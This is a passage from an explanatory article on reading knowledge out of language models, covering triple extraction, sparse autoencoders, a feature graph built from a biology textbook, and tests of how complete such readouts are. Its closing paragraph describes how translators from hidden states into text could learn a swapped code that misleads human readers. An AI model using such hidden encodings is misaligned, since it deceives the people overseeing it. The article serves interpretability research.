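The most obvious loss is information about time. From "Bashardost left Pakistan for France in 1981", the search takes (Bashardost, left, Pakistan), and the relation table translates this into Pakistan being one of his countries of residence, omitting that he had moved away. A sentence saying that Douglas Flint "will succeed" the current chairman of HSBC becomes a triple that gives him the title of chairman, although he didn't have it yet. A bare triple has no place for the start and end dates that Wikidata can attach to a statement.

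Negation can disappear too. Wang and colleagues' program removes auxiliary verbs, adjectives and adverbs from relation phrases before matching them to Wikidata. This sensibly treats "was originally born in" like "born in". But "never" is also an adverb, so "never lived in" could become "lived in", reversing the sentence's meaning. An open relation phrase could include "not", but Wikidata's list of relations has no general equivalent.

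A triple is also either in the graph or not, whereas a language model assigns probabilities. If a model gives "songwriter" 0.5, "poet" 0.3 and "plumber" 0.001, a graph that records only the top answer omits both "poet" and "plumber", even though the model rates "poet" far more likely. A graph could store the probability with each link, but few of the graphs discussed so far do anything similar.

Procedures are the hardest to represent as triples. A model that has learned to add could produce the triple (2, plus 3, 5), but listing all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 would take a million triples. A model that had memorised those sums would produce the same list as one that had learned to carry digits, and the two would differ only on larger numbers. Many of the attention heads that Elhelo and Geva examined carry out procedures, such as capitalising a word.

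### Sparse autoencoders

The natural response to these problems is to read more features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It can learn tens of thousands or even millions of features without needing a separate dimension of the hidden state for each one, and nobody has to specify in advance what the features represent.

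If x is a hidden state, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex)

x̂ = Dz

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E and D are learned matrices, z contains the activity of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. (Most versions also add constants.) Training typically reduces the sum of two terms, the squared reconstruction error |x − x̂|² and a penalty on the total activity in z. The penalty makes the features sparse, and therefore easier to interpret, but it also discourages the autoencoder from describing everything in x.

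We can see this in the three-pointed star. Let the rows of E and the columns of D be the three directions. The hidden state (1, 0) gives z = (1, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. The hidden state (0.5, 0.87), in which two features are active, gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and

x̂ = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.25, 0.43)

The autoencoder identified the right features, but its reconstruction is half as long as the original. By the usual measure, |x − x̂|²/|x|², 25% of the hidden state is unexplained.

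In a real model, the unexplained part could consist of features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned, relations between features that a sum can't express, or, as in this example, errors in the strength of features it did learn. We can't tell which from the size of the error. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. This suggests that the error contains something the model uses, although a random change is a lenient comparison because changes in most directions may barely affect a model's predictions.

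An autoencoder can represent the circle of weekdays by learning several features that point to different parts of it. A list of those features would look like separate weekdays, and a reader would find the circle only by noticing that the features lie in the same plane. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders in this way.

### A labelled graph of a biology textbook

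*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, April 2026) turned such a list into a knowledge graph. It used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 65,000 features in each of layers 20 and 21. The text was the textbook *Concepts of Biology*.

Most features that respond to a textbook have little to do with its subject, so the first step is to select the relevant ones. The program compares how strongly each feature responds to the biology book and to one world history and one physical geology textbook, then shortlists up to 30,000 features. A language model reads example sentences for each one and judges whether the feature's concept is visible in them, belongs to biology and is distinctive.

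The second step links the features that remain. In one graph, two features are neighbours if they tend to occur in the same sentences. The strength of the link is the number of sentences with both features divided by the number with at least one. If one feature occurs in 40 sentences, another occurs in 60, and 20 sentences contain both, the strength is 20/(40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. The same calculation works for paragraphs and chapters.

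The other graph has directed links from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates how the model gets from one layer to the next. For each token, the evidence that feature a supports feature b through the transcoder's unit k is the product of five numbers:

- 1 if a is active, otherwise 0
- how well a's direction matches what k responds to
- the activity of k
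- how well k's output matches b
- 1 if b is active, otherwise 0

The program adds these products over all tokens in the sentence and all units. Finally, a language model reads sentences that support each link and writes a label for it. For a link between "yellow" and "national park", the sentences were about Yellowstone, so a label about the colour would have been wrong.

This graph avoids some of the earlier omissions. It doesn't average over attention heads or start from a list of Wikidata relations, and its nodes can be concepts that no word in the sentence names. Winnicki and colleagues found that features from the same chapter lie close together in the graph, and that the parts of the chapter on the respiratory system occupy distinct but overlapping areas. This is encouraging, but the shortlist already favours features that concentrate in particular chapters, as they acknowledge, so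 some of the agreement between the graph and the chapters comes from how the features were selected.

The graph's filter also discards features that have no description and features described only by the surface form of words. A feature that nobody has managed to name therefore can't appear in the graph, even if the model relies on it. This may be reasonable for a graph that people are supposed to read, but it makes the graph a poor place to look for unfamiliar concepts.

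The directed links also leave out cases where one feature suppresses another, because the program replaces negative matches between directions with zero. Judging by the attention heads that Elhelo and Geva examined, suppression is probably not rare. The formula also requires both features to be active on the same token, so it would miss the transfer of information from "Dylan" to the last token in "Dylan works as a". Winnicki and colleagues suggest that future work add links that pass through attention.

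The reconstruction error enters at a specific step. To measure how much each feature contributes to unit k, they replace the hidden state x with its reconstruction x̂. If rₖ is the direction that k responds to, the exact relationship is

rₖ · x = rₖ · x̂ + rₖ · (x − x̂)

and the graph shows only the first term on the right. In the star example, with x = (0.5, 0.87) and a unit that responds to exactly this direction, the left side is 1 and each term on the right is 0.5. Half of the reason why the unit is active would have no node in the graph. Winnicki and colleagues are clear that their scores are not a complete account of the computation, and they don't claim that the links show the model's unique causal structure.

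They hope that such graphs will eventually help check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal processing. The omissions would seriously complicate this check, because if the written reasoning mentions a concept that is absent from the graph, the model may not have used it, or the filter may have removed it.

### Lower bounds

The simplest reply to the omission argument is to accept it. Wang and colleagues argue that their benchmark measures "a lower bound for what LMs know", so if the search misses something, the model contains more knowledge than the score reflects.

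This reply works only if the model has stored every correct triple the search returns. Nothing in the benchmark ensures this, because the search reads sentences that state the facts. Suppose 100 sentences each state a different fact, the model has stored 30 of these facts, and the search finds 60 of them by following the grammar. The supposed lower bound is then twice the true number.

Wang and colleagues' reasons for calling the score a lower bound don't resolve this problem. The errors they list, such as wrong noun phrases and gaps in the relation table, only make the search miss triples that are in the text, so fixing them would raise the score without adding to the knowledge stored in the model. The score might be a lower bound on how well attention marks the words that connect two entities, but only after subtracting the score from a shuffled attention matrix.

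The reply is more convincing for readouts whose input doesn't reveal the answer. When the linear formula recovers a capital from the name of a country, the capital can't have come from the sentence. After a correction for lucky guesses, the number of facts recovered this way is a lower bound on the number stored, though the bound can be very loose, as with CEOs.

### Claims that don't need a complete readout

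A partial readout can also support a positive claim without any assumption about the rest of the model. When Elhelo and Geva removed the attention heads that MAPS had identified for capitals, Pythia 12B could no longer name any of the capitals it was tested on. The existence of other relevant components wouldn't change the fact that the model needs something in this group. Claims that contain words like "only", "no" or "mostly" are different, because a single overlooked component could make them false:

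| Claim | Is a partial readout enough? |
|---|---|
| Some of these attention heads help the model recall capitals | Yes, with an intervention |
| This hidden state contains the person's occupation | Yes, if the input doesn't state it and the controls rule out guessing |
| Only these attention heads help the model recall capitals | No |
| The model doesn't know who runs this company | No |
| The model organises these concepts as a tree | No, especially if the readout can only return trees |

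People often want the second kind of claim. Someone who audits a model for a dangerous or biased association usually hopes to find nothing, and a partial readout supports that result least well. Combining several readouts would help only as far as they miss different things. For example, two methods that start from the embeddings of single tokens will both miss names that span several tokens.

### Running the model on the readout alone

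Researchers can test how complete a readout is by replacing the model's hidden states at some point with states reconstructed from the readout, then letting the model continue. If the readout contains everything the model uses at that point, the predictions should stay the same.

For a sparse autoencoder, this means replacing x with x̂. A common score compares the increase in the model's prediction error with the increase when the hidden state is removed altogether:

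share recovered = (error without the state − error with x̂)/(error without the state − normal error)

If the normal error is 3.0, the error without the hidden state is 8.0 and the error with the reconstruction is 3.5, the share recovered is 4.5/5 = 90%. A high share can be misleading, because removing a whole hidden state raises the error so much that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. The loss can also be expressed as the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so even this very large set of features left out a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

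An average over ordinary text can also hide a large loss on a particular topic. If the reconstruction loses a fact that matters for one token in 10,000 and adds 5 to the error on that token, the average rises by only 0.0005. A claim that a readout covers what a model knows about musicians therefore requires running the test on questions about musicians.

The same test could be run on the biology graph by deleting all features outside the filtered set, along with the reconstruction error, and measuring how many questions about the textbook the model still answers correctly. Winnicki and colleagues mainly evaluate whether the graph matches the book's chapters and whether its local views are readable. A graph could do well on both while omitting much of what the model needs to answer a question.

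MaMa's triples are harder to test because there is no way to turn (Dylan, is, songwriter) back into a hidden state. A rough substitute would be to block all attention weights except those along the paths the search selected, then see how much worse the model predicts the text. The model would probably do very badly, since these paths leave out most of what attention does. The result would measure how little of the model's processing the triples describe, but the triples could still be correct.

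A readout can also pass this test and still mislead. One of Bricman's proposals is to train a model together with two translators, one that turns its hidden states into ordinary text and one that turns the text back into hidden states. The model would continue from the translated states, so it would lose anything the text left out. But he points out that the translators could learn to write "blue" for red and "red" for blue. The model would lose no information, but a person reading the text would get the two colours wrong. He expects such a code to be hard to maintain, because red and blue have different associations and the swapped text would sometimes sound odd. A code that affected only a few rarely mentioned facts would be much harder to notice.
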